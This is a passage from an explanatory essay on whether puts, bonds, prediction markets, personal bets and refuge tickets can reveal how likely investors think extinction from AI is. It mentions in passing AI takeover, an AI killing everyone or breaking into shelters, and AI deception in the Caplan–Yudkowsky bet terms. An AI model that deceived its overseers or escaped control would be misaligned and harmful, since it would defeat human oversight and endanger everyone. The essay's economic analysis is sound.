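This is a tenth of what she spends. To break even, she needs the other $4,500 to come from crashes that humanity survives, which would need a probability of 4.5% a year. The puts are mostly insurance against ordinary crashes, with a little protection against extinction.

Puts are also likely to be expensive. If a dollar is worth twice as much in a crash, the state-price rule implies that a put paying 20 times its cost reflects a crash probability of only about 2.6%, ignoring interest. A pessimist who accepts this figure for ordinary crashes and adds 0.5% for extinction with a warning can expect to get back about $3,100 for every $5,000 she spends on puts. To break even, she would need to believe h is about 4.9% a year, which is a 39% chance of extinction within ten years, compared with Hubinger's 10%.

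Insurance can be worth buying at an expected loss, as fire insurance usually is, if it pays out when the buyer most needs money. Whether that is true just before extinction depends on what the buyer wants the money for. Someone who expects to die within a year can spend whatever retirement savings the crash has left her, so an extra $100,000 may be worth less to her than usual. Someone who could use the money to help prevent the disaster might value it far more. Cowen suggests that pessimists could also send their profits to Somalia to relieve suffering there in the remaining years.

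He also points out that if the world ends suddenly, a buyer who paid for the puts out of savings has given up nothing, because she would never have spent the money. But she bears the full cost if there is neither an extinction nor a crash. After 20 years she would have spent $100,000, which would have grown to about $165,000 if she had invested it at a return of 5% a year instead. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, showed how expensive waiting can be with the example of VXX, a fund that gains when investors expect larger market swings. It had lost 97% of its value in under five years. Going "long volatility" in this way is one of the trades Cowen mentioned in 2024.

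Cowen also replies in his posts that if markets are bad at pricing distant and unusual risks, as some pessimists say, puts should be a bargain. That follows only for the part of the risk that comes with a warning. Ignoring a danger that will kill everyone without notice doesn't make puts underpriced, because they would never pay out in that case.

Investors were already buying large numbers of puts in the autumn of 2026, but this demand was not a sign that more people expected extinction. Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market* describes former employees of technology companies who wanted to protect the fortunes they held in a few shares. Trading in options on CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power and has borrowed heavily, reached a record. Puts that would pay if its shares, then at about $55, fell below $35 by 2028 were among the most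 popular. These buyers feared that the AI boom might disappoint.

### Does refusing the trade show weak belief?

Cowen suspects that pessimists don't buy puts because they sense, deep down, that AI won't be so bad. In Marginal Revolution, he also wonders whether a dramatic fear holds their social group together, making them reluctant to replace it with a duller one, such as $100 billion in extra costs from cyberattacks.

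The argument has force against people who expect a series of ever larger and more visible AI disasters, think a crash is much likelier than the market does, and own no protection. They should either buy some or explain why not. It doesn't apply to someone like Chivers if he thinks the fatal outcome would come without a crash first. It is weak against someone who thinks h is 1% a year, because the puts in the example would lose money on average and might pay out when she had little use for the money.

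Few people of any opinion trade options, so not trading them is weak evidence about what a pessimist believes. Strange Loop Canon points out that pessimists can also commit their time and reputation, for example by campaigning to change people's minds. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic over the danger, which is better evidence of sincerity than buying puts every year would be. Others spend their savings or make personal bets with optimists. Cowen has identified a trade that some pessimists have overlooked, but he hasn't shown that they are insincere.

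### Do crash prices show that extinction is unlikely?

Cowen also drew a conclusion about the market as a whole. He wrote in 2024 that once people consider shorting, they start to see market prices as a referendum on predictions of doom, and that prices offer "basically zero support" for them. Hanson had earlier tried to put numbers on a similar idea. His *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, starts from a model by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who estimated how often investors expect sudden losses of capital, and how large. The model uses American share returns, interest rates, investment and other economic data from 1947 to 2008, though Hanson's figures are sometimes mistaken for odds read from option prices. He mentions options only at the end, as the trade he recommends to people who disagree.

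In the model, the chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years is

1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α]

Here λ is the number of shocks per year, which Pindyck and Wang put at 0.734, and α describes how quickly larger shocks become rarer. They estimate α at 23.17, so the average shock destroys only about 4% of capital. The chance of losing at least 15% in a shock within 50 years is 57%. Hanson applied the formula to much larger losses over two centuries and found a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance of losing 80% or more.

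These results depend heavily on α. Barro and a co-author had estimated it at 6.27 from historical falls in consumption. With that value, Hanson found an 85% chance of losing half of all capital over two centuries, a 0.6% chance of losing 80%, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 95%. He acknowledged that markets wouldn't price extinction itself, but asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95% of capital.

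Extinction may not be a larger version of an ordinary economic disaster, although the question depends on that assumption. An AI could kill everyone and leave the factories and data centers standing. Hanson noted that very large disasters might not follow the same pattern as small ones, and one of his readers gave nuclear war as an example. Once a nuclear war between great powers has begun, it may be more likely to be devastating than small, so the frequency of minor shocks is a poor guide to the danger.

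Another reader of Overcoming Bias looked up the price of a put on the S&P 500 expiring in December 2015, roughly two years away at the time. It cost $0.65 and would pay $124 if the index fell by 90%. If the put could pay only after such a fall, a ticket paying one dollar in the same event would cost about half a cent. Read directly as a probability, that price implies a 0.5% chance in two years, far more than the model's one in a hundred trillion for a loss of 80% or more in two centuries.

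A reply to this comment noted that the model includes strong risk aversion, so the two might be compatible. Barro assumes that halving people's consumption makes a dollar eight times as valuable. The same price then implies a probability of about 0.07% if the crash would halve consumption. If the crash would cut consumption by 90%, a dollar would be worth a thousand times as much, and the implied probability would be about 0.0005%. The estimate based on Barro's α lies within this range, at about 0.006% per two years for a loss of at least 80%, while the one based on Pindyck and Wang's α lies far below it. A single option price is therefore compatible with probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, even for a crash that people survive.

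Property rights may also fail before the puts pay. One of Hanson's readers asked who would buy protection against losing 80% of all wealth if nobody expected courts and contracts to survive such a loss. Demand for the puts would then be low, and an observer would underestimate the danger. Estimates based on share returns can overstate it, because the fear that someone will seize property affects shares in the same way as the fear that a disaster will destroy capital, even though seized capital still exists.

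Even with working courts, put prices would reveal little about extinction. In the earlier example, a ticket paying one dollar in a crash costs 5 cents when investors see a 2.6% chance of an ordinary crash and no risk of extinction. If they all believed that h was 1%, with a warning half the time, the price would rise to about 6 cents. Raising the chance of an ordinary crash from 2.6% to 3.1% would have nearly the same effect. If they expected extinction to come only without warning, the ticket would still cost 5% of the price of a safe bond, whether h was 1% or 10%.

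## The case that extinction has no market price

Puts are a poor guide to sudden extinction because they never pay out when it happens. According to the missing-market position, even a contract that paid if and only if humanity died out would be worthless, however likely extinction was. If so, investors who feared extinction would have no way to express that fear through market prices, and calm markets would be weak evidence that investors were unworried.

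### Who would collect?

If someone held a ticket that paid $1 million if everyone died by the end of next year, they could never spend the money, because they would be dead. The seller would be dead too and couldn't pay, and there would be no court to enforce the debt or exchange to settle the trade.

A well-designed contract could avoid some of these problems. The seller could put the $1 million into an account in advance, and software could release it without a court. Hindustan Times suggests that AIs would be the natural sellers of insurance against an AI takeover, because they would survive it.

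None of this makes the ticket worth buying, because the buyer would still be dead when it paid out. Life insurance also pays out after a death, but people buy it for someone who will outlive them, and extinction leaves no such person. A few people might want to leave money to wild animals or AIs, but Andrews and Farboodi assume that human investors place no value on payments after human extinction, which seems close to the truth.

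Nobody would therefore pay anything for the ticket. Everybody would gladly sell it, even people who were sure the world was about to end, since they would lose the $1 million only when they no longer had a use for it. With many sellers and no buyers, the price would be zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or 90%.

### A discount factor of zero

In asset pricing, the discount factor M is zero after extinction. Textbooks normally rule out a zero M. If M were zero in some outcome, a ticket that paid a dollar in that outcome would cost nothing, and traders would buy such tickets until they were no longer free. Andrews and Farboodi argue that extinction can be an exception, because traders have no reason to buy a ticket if nobody will be alive to enjoy the payoff. They replace the usual condition, that M is always above zero, with the weaker condition that it is never below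 zero.

With this small change, the usual method of finding a probability, dividing the state price by M, no longer works. In the earlier crash example, dividing a state price of 9.5 cents by an M of 1.9 gives the correct probability of 5%. For extinction, the state price and M are both zero, so the price is consistent with any probability.

Prices for lesser disasters don't help, because the value of protection rises as a disaster gets worse and then drops to zero when nobody is left. If halving people's consumption makes a dollar eight times as valuable to them, as in Barro's 2005 model, cutting it by 99% makes a dollar a million times as valuable. If such a fall had a 1% chance of happening, a ticket that paid a dollar only if it happened would cost almost as much as a safe bond that paid a dollar either way. If the disaster killed everyone, the ticket would be worth nothing.

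Modelers can easily get this wrong by treating extinction as a year of zero consumption. The standard formulas then make an extra dollar infinitely valuable, as it might be to someone starving. Chen (2026) had AI agents write most of *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper on AI and share prices, and mentions this among their minor mathematical errors. Chen notes that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero.

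### Why comparing two prices does not help

Investors often learn about a risk by comparing two assets, one of which would lose more value if it happened. Andrews and Farboodi found that this fails for extinction if both assets pay on the same date, and simple algebra shows why.

Let P be the chance of extinction before that date, and let X be what the first asset pays. Its price is the average of M times X. That average has two parts, one for survival and one for extinction:

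price of X = (1 − P) × E[M × X | survival] + P × 0

The first E[...] is an average over only those outcomes in which people survive. The second part is zero because M is zero. The same holds for a second asset that pays Z on the same date. Dividing one price by the other gives

(price of X) / (price of Z) = E[M × X | survival] / E[M × Z | survival]

The factor 1 − P cancels, and what remains depends only on what investors expect if people survive.

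Suppose that if survival were certain, a bond paying one dollar in ten years would cost 87 cents, and a claim on a company's dividend in the same year would cost 58 cents. A 10% chance of extinction before then lowers the prices to about 78 cents and 52 cents. A 50% chance lowers them to 43.5 cents and 29 cents. Whatever the chance of extinction, the bond costs one and a half times as much as the dividend claim.

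Options behave the same way. If two puts that expire on the same day cost $3 and $1, a 10% chance of sudden extinction before then lowers their prices to $2.70 and 90 cents. The ratio between them may show how deep a crash investors fear, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, because that chance lowers both prices by the same proportion.

Standard methods for reading probabilities from option prices hide the problem. They divide each state price by the price of a safe bond that pays on the same date, so that the results add up to 100%. This division cancels the probability of survival, 1 − P. A 3% chance of a crash implied by option prices is therefore conditional on somebody being alive to collect.

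Andrews and Farboodi use the result in their study of bond yields around the release of new AI models. If the ratio of two such prices changes, investors must have changed their minds about something other than the chance of extinction.

Extinction risk can change the relative prices of assets that pay on different dates. A share can pay dividends for many decades, so a lasting danger affects it more than a ten-year bond. If investors permanently raise their estimate of the yearly extinction risk h by one percentage point, and their other expectations stay the same, a share that sells for 20 times its dividend loses about 17% of its value and the bond about 10%. But the ratio of their prices would change by the same amount if investors instead became one percentage point more impatient, so an observer couldn't tell which had happened.

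A result in Chen seems at first to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. Chen models a small yearly chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's by 25%. Dividends on AI shares then more than triple, while other dividends rise by only 20%. Households therefore pay extra for AI shares as partial insurance against losing their livelihoods. With a 1% yearly chance, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly double that of other shares. The gap narrows if a singularity is more likely to kill everyone.

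The price gap narrows as the fatal share of singularities rises because Chen holds the total chance of a singularity fixed. A higher fatal share therefore means a lower chance of a singularity that leaves survivors to collect the AI dividends. With Chen's numbers, a claim on next year's AI dividends costs about 6% more than a claim on other dividends, per dollar of current dividend, if no singularity is fatal. The difference falls to about 3% if half of them are fatal, but it is also about 3% if singularities are half as likely and never fatal. The gap shows how much investors fear a singularity that they would live through, and supporters of the interest-rate argument largely agree. Chow and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that high share prices for chip makers could reflect only hopes for AI that goes well.

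### What the price of a bond still contains

Although the chance of extinction cancels out of a ratio, it remains in the price of each asset. For a safe bond, which pays one dollar if anyone is alive to receive it, the equation is

bond price = (1 − P) × value of the dollar given survival

Suppose a bond that pays a dollar in ten years costs 78 cents. If investors see no risk of extinction before then, the bond yields 2.5% a year. If they see a 10% risk, they would pay 87 cents for the same bond if survival were certain, because 90% of 87 is about 78. At that price it would yield only 1.4% a year. The table shows other combinations that produce the 78-cent price.

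| Chance of extinction within ten years | Value of the dollar given survival | Yield if survival were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 cents | 2.5% |
| 5% | 82 cents | 2.0% |
| 10% | 87 cents | 1.4% |
| 20% | 97.5 cents | 0.3% |
| 50% | $1.56 | −4.3% |

The last row is hard to believe, since it requires people to value a dollar in ten years at more than a dollar and a half today. The other rows are all plausible, and the price can't distinguish between them because it gives one equation with two unknowns.

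Adding more bonds doesn't solve the problem. A 20-year bond adds a second price, but it also adds two unknowns, the chance of surviving for 20 years and the value of a dollar in 20 years given survival. Thirty bonds, one maturing in each of the next 30 years, give 30 equations with 60 unknowns. An observer can narrow down the unknowns only by assuming something about how they are related, for example that impatience is the same every year.

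Even that assumption doesn't separate impatience from extinction risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on earlier models in which the risk of death, whether of one person or of all humanity, has the same mathematical form as ordinary discounting of the future. Someone with 2% impatience who expects no risk of extinction values future money the same way as someone with 1% impatience who expects a 1% yearly risk. Their saving and borrowing would not show which of them expected the risk.

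Even if an economist learned the value of a dollar given survival and used it to work out P, the result would combine the chance of extinction with the chance of an age so rich that nobody needed money. Money would be worthless in either case.

### Is every bond already a bet on survival?

Supporters of the interest-rate argument can reply that a market in extinction risk already exists. Anyone who buys a bond gives up money now for a payment that is useful only if people survive, while anyone who borrows gains if the world ends before the debt is due. On this view, people trade enormous sums on human survival every day, so it doesn't matter that nobody sells a contract on extinction itself.

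The reply is correct but limited. If savers take the danger of extinction seriously, bonds are cheaper today, so the common claim that extinction risk has no effect on prices because nobody would be left to trade is overstated.

But to interpret the price of a bet on survival, an observer needs another price to compare it with. In the crash example, leaving interest aside, a safe bond that pays a dollar costs a dollar, and a ticket that pays a dollar only if there is no crash costs 90.5 cents. The bond pays in a crash and the ticket doesn't, so the difference of 9.5 cents is the price of a dollar in a crash. To do the same for extinction, the observer would need a claim that was worth a dollar to its owner whether or not humanity survived, and no such claim exists. A bond issuer could promise to keep paying after extinction, but the bond would cost the same with or without that promise, so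 the difference would be zero whatever the risk.

That leaves only a dollar today to compare the bond with. The comparison gives the interest rate, which depends on impatience, growth and uncertainty as well as extinction risk. Chow and colleagues take their figures for these other factors from economic research and growth forecasts, so any extinction risk they infer comes partly from the market and partly from those figures. Someone deciding whether to borrow knows how impatient she is and can judge whether the rate is too low for her, but an observer can't directly observe how impatient everyone in the bond market is.

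### A 10% chance of nuclear apocalypse

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the strategist Peter Berezin applied the missing-market argument to investment advice in a BCA Research client note, *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*. Business Insider's *A financial-research firm says there is a 10% chance of nuclear apocalypse* (2022) quotes the note's estimate of a 10% chance of a "civilization-ending global nuclear war" within 12 months, with a huge margin of error. Berezin still advised investors to stay optimistic about shares over the same period, because their portfolios wouldn't matter to them if a missile were heading toward them.

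Some news outlets took him to mean that shares would rise in a nuclear war. He denied this in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022), saying that shares would collapse along with everything else and that no hedge existed. Investors could prepare only for the other 90%, in which he expected a panic and then a recovery. Wall Street veteran Art Cashin tells a similar story about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When he tried to sell shares on a rumor that missiles were in the air, his mentor told him to buy, because if the rumor was true the trade would never clear and, he added, they would all be dead.

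Berezin's advice is sound for someone choosing between shares and bonds. If both would be worthless after a war, the chance of war lowers the value of each by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is the better buy, as the price-ratio result implies. But it does affect whether to buy either. Suppose a share and a bond will each be worth $100 in a year if there is no war. Leaving ordinary interest and risk aside, an investor who sees a 10% chance of war should pay at most $90 for either. If both cost $100, she should buy neither and spend the money now.

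The economist Willem Buiter made a related objection in *Pricing existential risk* (Oman Observer, 2022). He agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, but not that investors should therefore largely ignore the risk in financial decisions. The fair value of a share depends on all possible futures, including those with no profits. The same is true of government debt, because even the safest borrowers would default if a war destroyed the state. Buiter thought investors were underestimating the danger and therefore overpricing shares, though it is debatable what "overpricing" means if nobody can ever profit from the mistake.

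If investors had shared Berezin's estimate and acted on it when deciding how much to save, they would have demanded about 11% extra on a one-year loan. One-year US government bonds paid less than 2% at the time. Most investors probably thought the risk was far below 10%. But some may have followed a rule like the one in MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon*, which is to invest as if nuclear war won't happen. If people apply that rule to how much they save as well as to what they buy, even bond prices won't reflect their fear. Berezin thought the constant danger of war might lead households to save less, which would help push interest rates up.

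A war that ended civilization might still leave survivors, who would badly want food and medicine but couldn't rely on anyone to honor a contract. They could still use what they already had. MoneyWeek suggests physical gold, and Berezin bought potassium iodide, a treatment for exposure to radiation. A day or so later his pharmacy had sold out, and sellers on Amazon were asking ten times the usual price. Stored goods are useful without a counterparty or a court, so their prices can rise when people fear a war they might survive, but nobody can stock up on anything that will be useful after extinction.

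Even financial hedges might pay off in a smaller nuclear war. CFA Institute's *Nuclear Conflict* (2022) criticizes investors who assume that no preparation could matter, and points out that many people would survive a limited exchange and still care about their jobs and savings. Berezin's reasoning doesn't apply to those survivors.

### Insurers and AI

Markets do price some of the milder dangers of AI. Hindustan Times reports that shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, more than doubled in six months, partly because investors expect more hacking with AI. The shares reached nearly 200 times forecast earnings.

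Insurance has developed more slowly. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which sets standards for the industry, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many kinds of claim. Several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. Even physical damage to data centers is hard to insure, and the startups that hope to offer the missing coverage are tiny.

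The article explains that insurers can price a risk when they have evidence about how often it happens, as they do for floods and wildfires, but the dangers of AI are too new to provide such evidence. It calls the most extreme of these dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable", even for someone who could calculate the odds.

An insurer with better data, or one that charged a high enough premium, could cover a hospital against AI-enabled fraud, because the hospital would still exist to make a claim. No amount of data would create a buyer for extinction insurance, because nobody would survive to collect. For now, the exclusions mean that outsiders have no premiums from which to infer how likely insurers think the smaller AI disasters are.

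## The case for contracts that pay out while people are still alive

Insurance against extinction is worthless because nobody could collect on it. Some economists and forecasters think better design can solve the problem, either by moving the payment forward or by tying it to something that living people can observe. Worried people would then have a reason to trade on their fears, and the price might carry the information that ordinary markets lack. Such a contract would have to meet several conditions:

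- Both sides expect to gain by joining.
- The winner can collect the money and has time to use it.
- Traders do best by acting on what they really believe.
- Somebody alive can judge who won.
- The loser's payment is secure.
- Nobody profits by causing the event.
- If the contract pays on a substitute for extinction, the link between the two is known and stays stable.

Fire insurance meets these conditions so routinely that few people notice them. Contracts about extinction tend to meet one at the expense of another.

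### Bets paid in advance

The $250 bet mentioned earlier repeats an older one. In January, Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that advanced AI will soon end the world. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if that hasn't happened by January 1, 2030. The optimist pays first, so a pessimist who turns out to be right will have had years to spend the money.

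Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins outright if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and an agreed third party decides doubtful cases. If everyone seems to be alive, the possibility of deception by an AI doesn't count. The bet also passes to both men's heirs, though Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

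To see how pessimistic someone must be to gain from these terms, suppose that people who were certain to survive would want a real return of 3% a year for waiting. To them, $100 in 2017 is worth as much as $147 in 2030. The bet is fair if the expected repayment is also $147:

200 × (1 − P) = 100 × 1.03¹³ ≈ 147

The break-even chance of extinction, P, is therefore about 27%. If people want a return of only 1%, the $100 is worth $114 in 2030 and the break-even chance rises to 43%. At a 3% return, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 60% and an optimist who puts it at 1% would both be glad to bet. The pessimist expects to repay $80 for something worth $147, and the optimist expects to receive $198.

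The new bet, with Greg Colbourn, doubles the optimist's money in less than four years, so only a more worried person should accept it. The last column of the table shows the optimist's break-even point if he thinks there is only an 80% chance that a surviving pessimist will pay.

| Bet | Real return wanted for waiting | Break-even if repayment is certain | Optimist's break-even at 80% repayment |
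|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in 2017 for $200 in 2030 | 1% | 43% | 29% |
| $100 in 2017 for $200 in 2030 | 3% | 27% | 8% |
| $250 in 2026 for $500 in 2030 | 1% | 48% | 35% |
| $250 in 2026 for $500 in 2030 | 3% | 44% | 30% |

Doubts about repayment can stop a bet that would otherwise suit both sides. In the second row, someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance would refuse to pay the $100, even if he knew a pessimist eager to take it.

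Caplan's willingness to bet is limited evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 in something like a bond, the end of the world would have made that as worthless to him as Yudkowsky's debt. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of 5.5% a year, so if bonds yield less than that and he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, he does better by betting, whatever the chance of extinction. Caplan himself describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. He would also have given the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect after any of them.

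The pessimist's side of the bet is more informative, but only if she wants the money for its own sake. Yudkowsky had another motive. He asked Caplan to tell readers that he strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets. Other pessimists may bet to show that they are serious, or because nobody else will lend to them as cheaply. Someone who plans to give the money to a campaign against dangerous AI may think a dollar does twice as much good now as in 2030. She would break even on these terms if she saw no risk of extinction.

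Some people who worry about AI have objected that the bet gives a careful pessimist nothing. Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $136 on the day he received $100 to be sure of having $200 in 2030, assuming a real return of 3%. That would have left him with $36 less to spend before the end of the world. If he spent the $100 instead, he benefited, but Caplan had to trust him to find $200 later.

The objection holds for money kept in reserve, but a pessimist can also repay from what she earns if the world survives. The bet could give her a year after the deadline to do so. That works for a $200 bet between two public figures with reputations to protect. For $200,000, the optimist would want security, perhaps a claim on the pessimist's house, where she could keep living during the bet. Such a claim would be much like a mortgage, and private bettors may struggle to get a court to enforce it.

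### Ordinary prediction markets

Prediction markets handle repayment better, because traders put up their stakes in advance. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that monthly trading grew from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. People trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and they usually take the price as the event's probability. But this interpretation is wrong when the event is related to extinction.

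Consider a trader who buys such a contract for p dollars that she would otherwise have kept as savings until the payment date. Leave interest aside. If everyone dies first, the contract and the savings are both worthless, so she can ignore that outcome. If people survive, she has given up p dollars, and she receives a dollar if the event happened. Her expected cost is p × P(survival), and her expected gain is P(event and survival). She is indifferent when the two are equal:

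p = P(event and survival) / P(survival)

The price equals the probability of the event given survival. If the event is extinction, that probability is zero, and so is the price. For other events, the price can be higher or lower than the event's overall probability.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die roll comes up 4, 5 or 6. The true chance is 50%. Now suppose that everyone will die if the roll is 1. Traders care only about the other five numbers, and three of those pay, so the contract trades at 60 cents.

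The size of the error follows from the same formula:

price − true chance = P(extinction) × [P(event given survival) − P(event given extinction)]

For the die, this is one sixth of 60 points, or 10 points. The error cannot exceed the chance that extinction comes before the contract pays, so a one-year market with a 1% risk of extinction is off by at most one cent. Contracts that run for decades could be much further off if traders take the danger seriously.

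Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will agree to halt the most advanced AI. If the risk of extinction before payment is 5% with an agreement and 25% without one, a contract on the agreement should trade at 24 cents, which overstates its chance. For warning signs, the price understates the chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people, and that half of such disasters go on to kill everyone before the market can pay. If nothing else threatens extinction, a contract on the disaster should trade at about 5 cents, roughly half the true chance, and a newspaper that quoted that price would understate a danger that readers most need to know about.

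To work backwards from the error to the risk of extinction, an observer needs to know the true chance of the event being traded. This is easy with the die, since everybody knows that the true chance is 50%. Nobody has an independent figure for the true chance of an AI treaty, so a price of 24 cents might mean a 20% chance and a lot of fear of extinction, or a 24% chance and no fear.

A pessimist can still use the bias. If other traders ignore extinction and sell the treaty contract at 20 cents, she can buy it and expect to be paid in the futures where she is most likely to be alive. This design comes closer than most to meeting the conditions, because strangers will sell to her without having any view on extinction. But the sellers profit if the treaty fails, so they might lobby against it.

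Some markets do cover extinction directly. A September 2024 copy of the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* links to two of them. One, on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, stood at 7%. The other, on almost the same question but due to be cancelled in 2027, stood at 12%. By the formula, both should have been near zero.

Manifold uses play money, so users risk little by giving an opinion. Traders who wanted to correct the 7% price would have had to tie up 93 units for more than five years to gain seven. They had even less reason to correct the price of the 12% question, because cancelling it in 2027 would return everyone's stake. These prices may reflect what users sincerely think, as a poll would, but the prospect of profit doesn't keep them accurate.

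A more carefully written Manifold question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong. Its rules cancel the question if every human dies within two years of the automation. This makes explicit the condition of human survival, which other long-term markets leave unstated.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson looked for something that people would value until very close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed selling tickets to a shelter built to survive most disasters, perhaps in a mine. It would house 40 hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and 30 amateurs, and would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would entitle an amateur to a place during a particular period. Because the place itself is the payout, the holder wouldn't need to collect any money after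 a catastrophe.

A ticket's price would depend on much more than the risk of disaster. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson lists interest rates, people's wealth, the local economy, the number of places for sale, the chance of arriving too late and the chance that staff turn a ticket holder away. To remove some of these influences, he proposes building a matching resort near each refuge, just as spartan but without the protection. The number of resort tickets people give up for one refuge ticket would then measure the danger.

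Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, and a place in the refuge during a disaster would be worth $1 million. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening that week, and a ticket holder has a 50% chance of getting in, the protection is worth

0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500

A refuge ticket then costs twice as much as a resort ticket. But its price wouldn't change if a disaster were half as likely and holders were sure of getting in, or if a disaster were a tenth as likely and people valued a place at $10 million. Dividing by the resort price roughly corrects for interest rates, but it doesn't separate the chance of disaster from trust in the staff or the value people put on survival.

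Buyers may doubt that their tickets will be honored. One reader of *Refuge Markets* expected those in power to confiscate the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations. Hanson replies in the later post that useful prices require only a substantial chance that the staff will honor tickets. He mainly wants to compare policies, and a general fear of being turned away doesn't harm that comparison unless the fear is stronger under one policy than another. It does matter, however, for estimating how likely the disaster is.

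To compare policies, Hanson would sell some tickets that are valid only if, say, governments begin a large program to cool the climate. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets when the program goes ahead than when it doesn't, he would take this as a sign that the program makes disaster less likely. This inference can fail if governments would cool the climate only in an emergency. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives a similar example, in which politicians adopt a health measure only when many people are dying. A market could then correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even though the measure saves lives.

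The tickets also measure the risk of disasters short of extinction, because they gain value only if the people in the refuge would survive. Hanson suggests building refuges of different strengths, so that the gap between their ticket prices would indicate how severe a disaster people expect. That could work fairly well for pandemics or nuclear war, but less well for an AI trying to kill everyone, since it might be able to get into the refuges.

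As an example of what a refuge would cost, Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that can keep 36 people alive for four years, which is just under $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the full cost, so he expects someone would have to subsidize the refuge for the information and the improved odds of survival.

### Contracts on near misses

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about several of these designs, thinks refuge tickets might well pay out but doubts that they would make people's beliefs more accurate. He argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that traders who overestimate the risk lose money steadily, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. If the true risk is 1% a year, someone who believes it is 0.1% and sells protection cheaply has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a loss and looking like a better forecaster than a rival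 who estimated the risk correctly.

He suggests markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or a nuclear or biotech accident. These happen more often than extinction and leave survivors, so both optimists and pessimists lose money when they are wrong, and prices can become more accurate.

Prices in such a market would reveal how often traders expect near misses. To get from there to extinction, an observer needs a second number:

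yearly extinction risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss turns into extinction

Astronomers can use geometry to estimate what share of meteors passing near the Earth will hit it. The Earth fills about one part in 3,600 of the disc inside the Moon's orbit, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 3,600 objects that cross the disc at random will hit the planet. Astronomers can then estimate how many of those would be large enough to kill everyone. No such calculation exists for AI. If market prices implied one serious loss of control over an AI system every five years, the extinction risk would be 1% a year if one in 20 such events ended in extinction, and 0.01% if one in 2,000 did.

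The link may also shift over time. More reported incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or that people are watching it more closely, and a frightening incident might lead to rules that prevent the next one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions to find the near-term events that would most change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. This method can identify better substitutes, but the strength of the link is still a matter of expert opinion, untested by any market.

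Caplan has also made a bet of this type, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, at least one of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened, such as a manyfold increase in world output. Caplan judges what is plausible, which only works between people who trust each other. Because the bet covers both feast and famine, its terms would be little help in estimating the chance of famine alone.

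Near-miss contracts could also pay people to cause a near miss. The Nation describes a Polymarket account that bet $33,000 that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be removed, and made a $400,000 profit when American forces seized him in January 2026. In the 24 hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, traders placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 on a strike. Senator Chris Murphy thought some of the people deciding on the war probably had a financial interest in it. *Mantic Monday*, a column from January 2026, defends insider trading on the grounds that it makes prices more accurate, even though it hurts other traders. This defense is reasonable when insiders only know about an event, but weaker when they can cause it.

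Traders may even pressure the person whose account settles a bet. People who had bet that no Iranian missile would hit Israel on March 10 demanded that Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, change his account of a strike that day. One, who had staked $900,000, threatened his life. Winners can also go unpaid. Kalshi, the other large exchange, took $54 million in bets on when Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would leave power. It didn't allow betting on death, so it cancelled the bets after he was killed. The same rule would presumably apply to a contract on deaths caused by AI.

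### Forecasts scored against other forecasts

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that good proxies for extinction are hard to find and that forecasters would wait too long to learn whether they were right. The alternative is to pay forecasters now, according to how well they predict one another's forecasts. Winners can then collect their money, people are alive to score the forecasts, and nobody profits from causing a disaster. It remains uncertain whether honest and accurate forecasts would earn the most.

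Trading alone won't ensure that the prices of long-term contracts are accurate. *Save 2050* (2026) points out that the price of an ordinary futures contract has to meet the price of the commodity on the day it expires, which gives traders a target. A contract about 2050 has no such anchor for decades, so sentiment can dominate its price. The paper proposes using scores based on other people's predictions as an artificial anchor.

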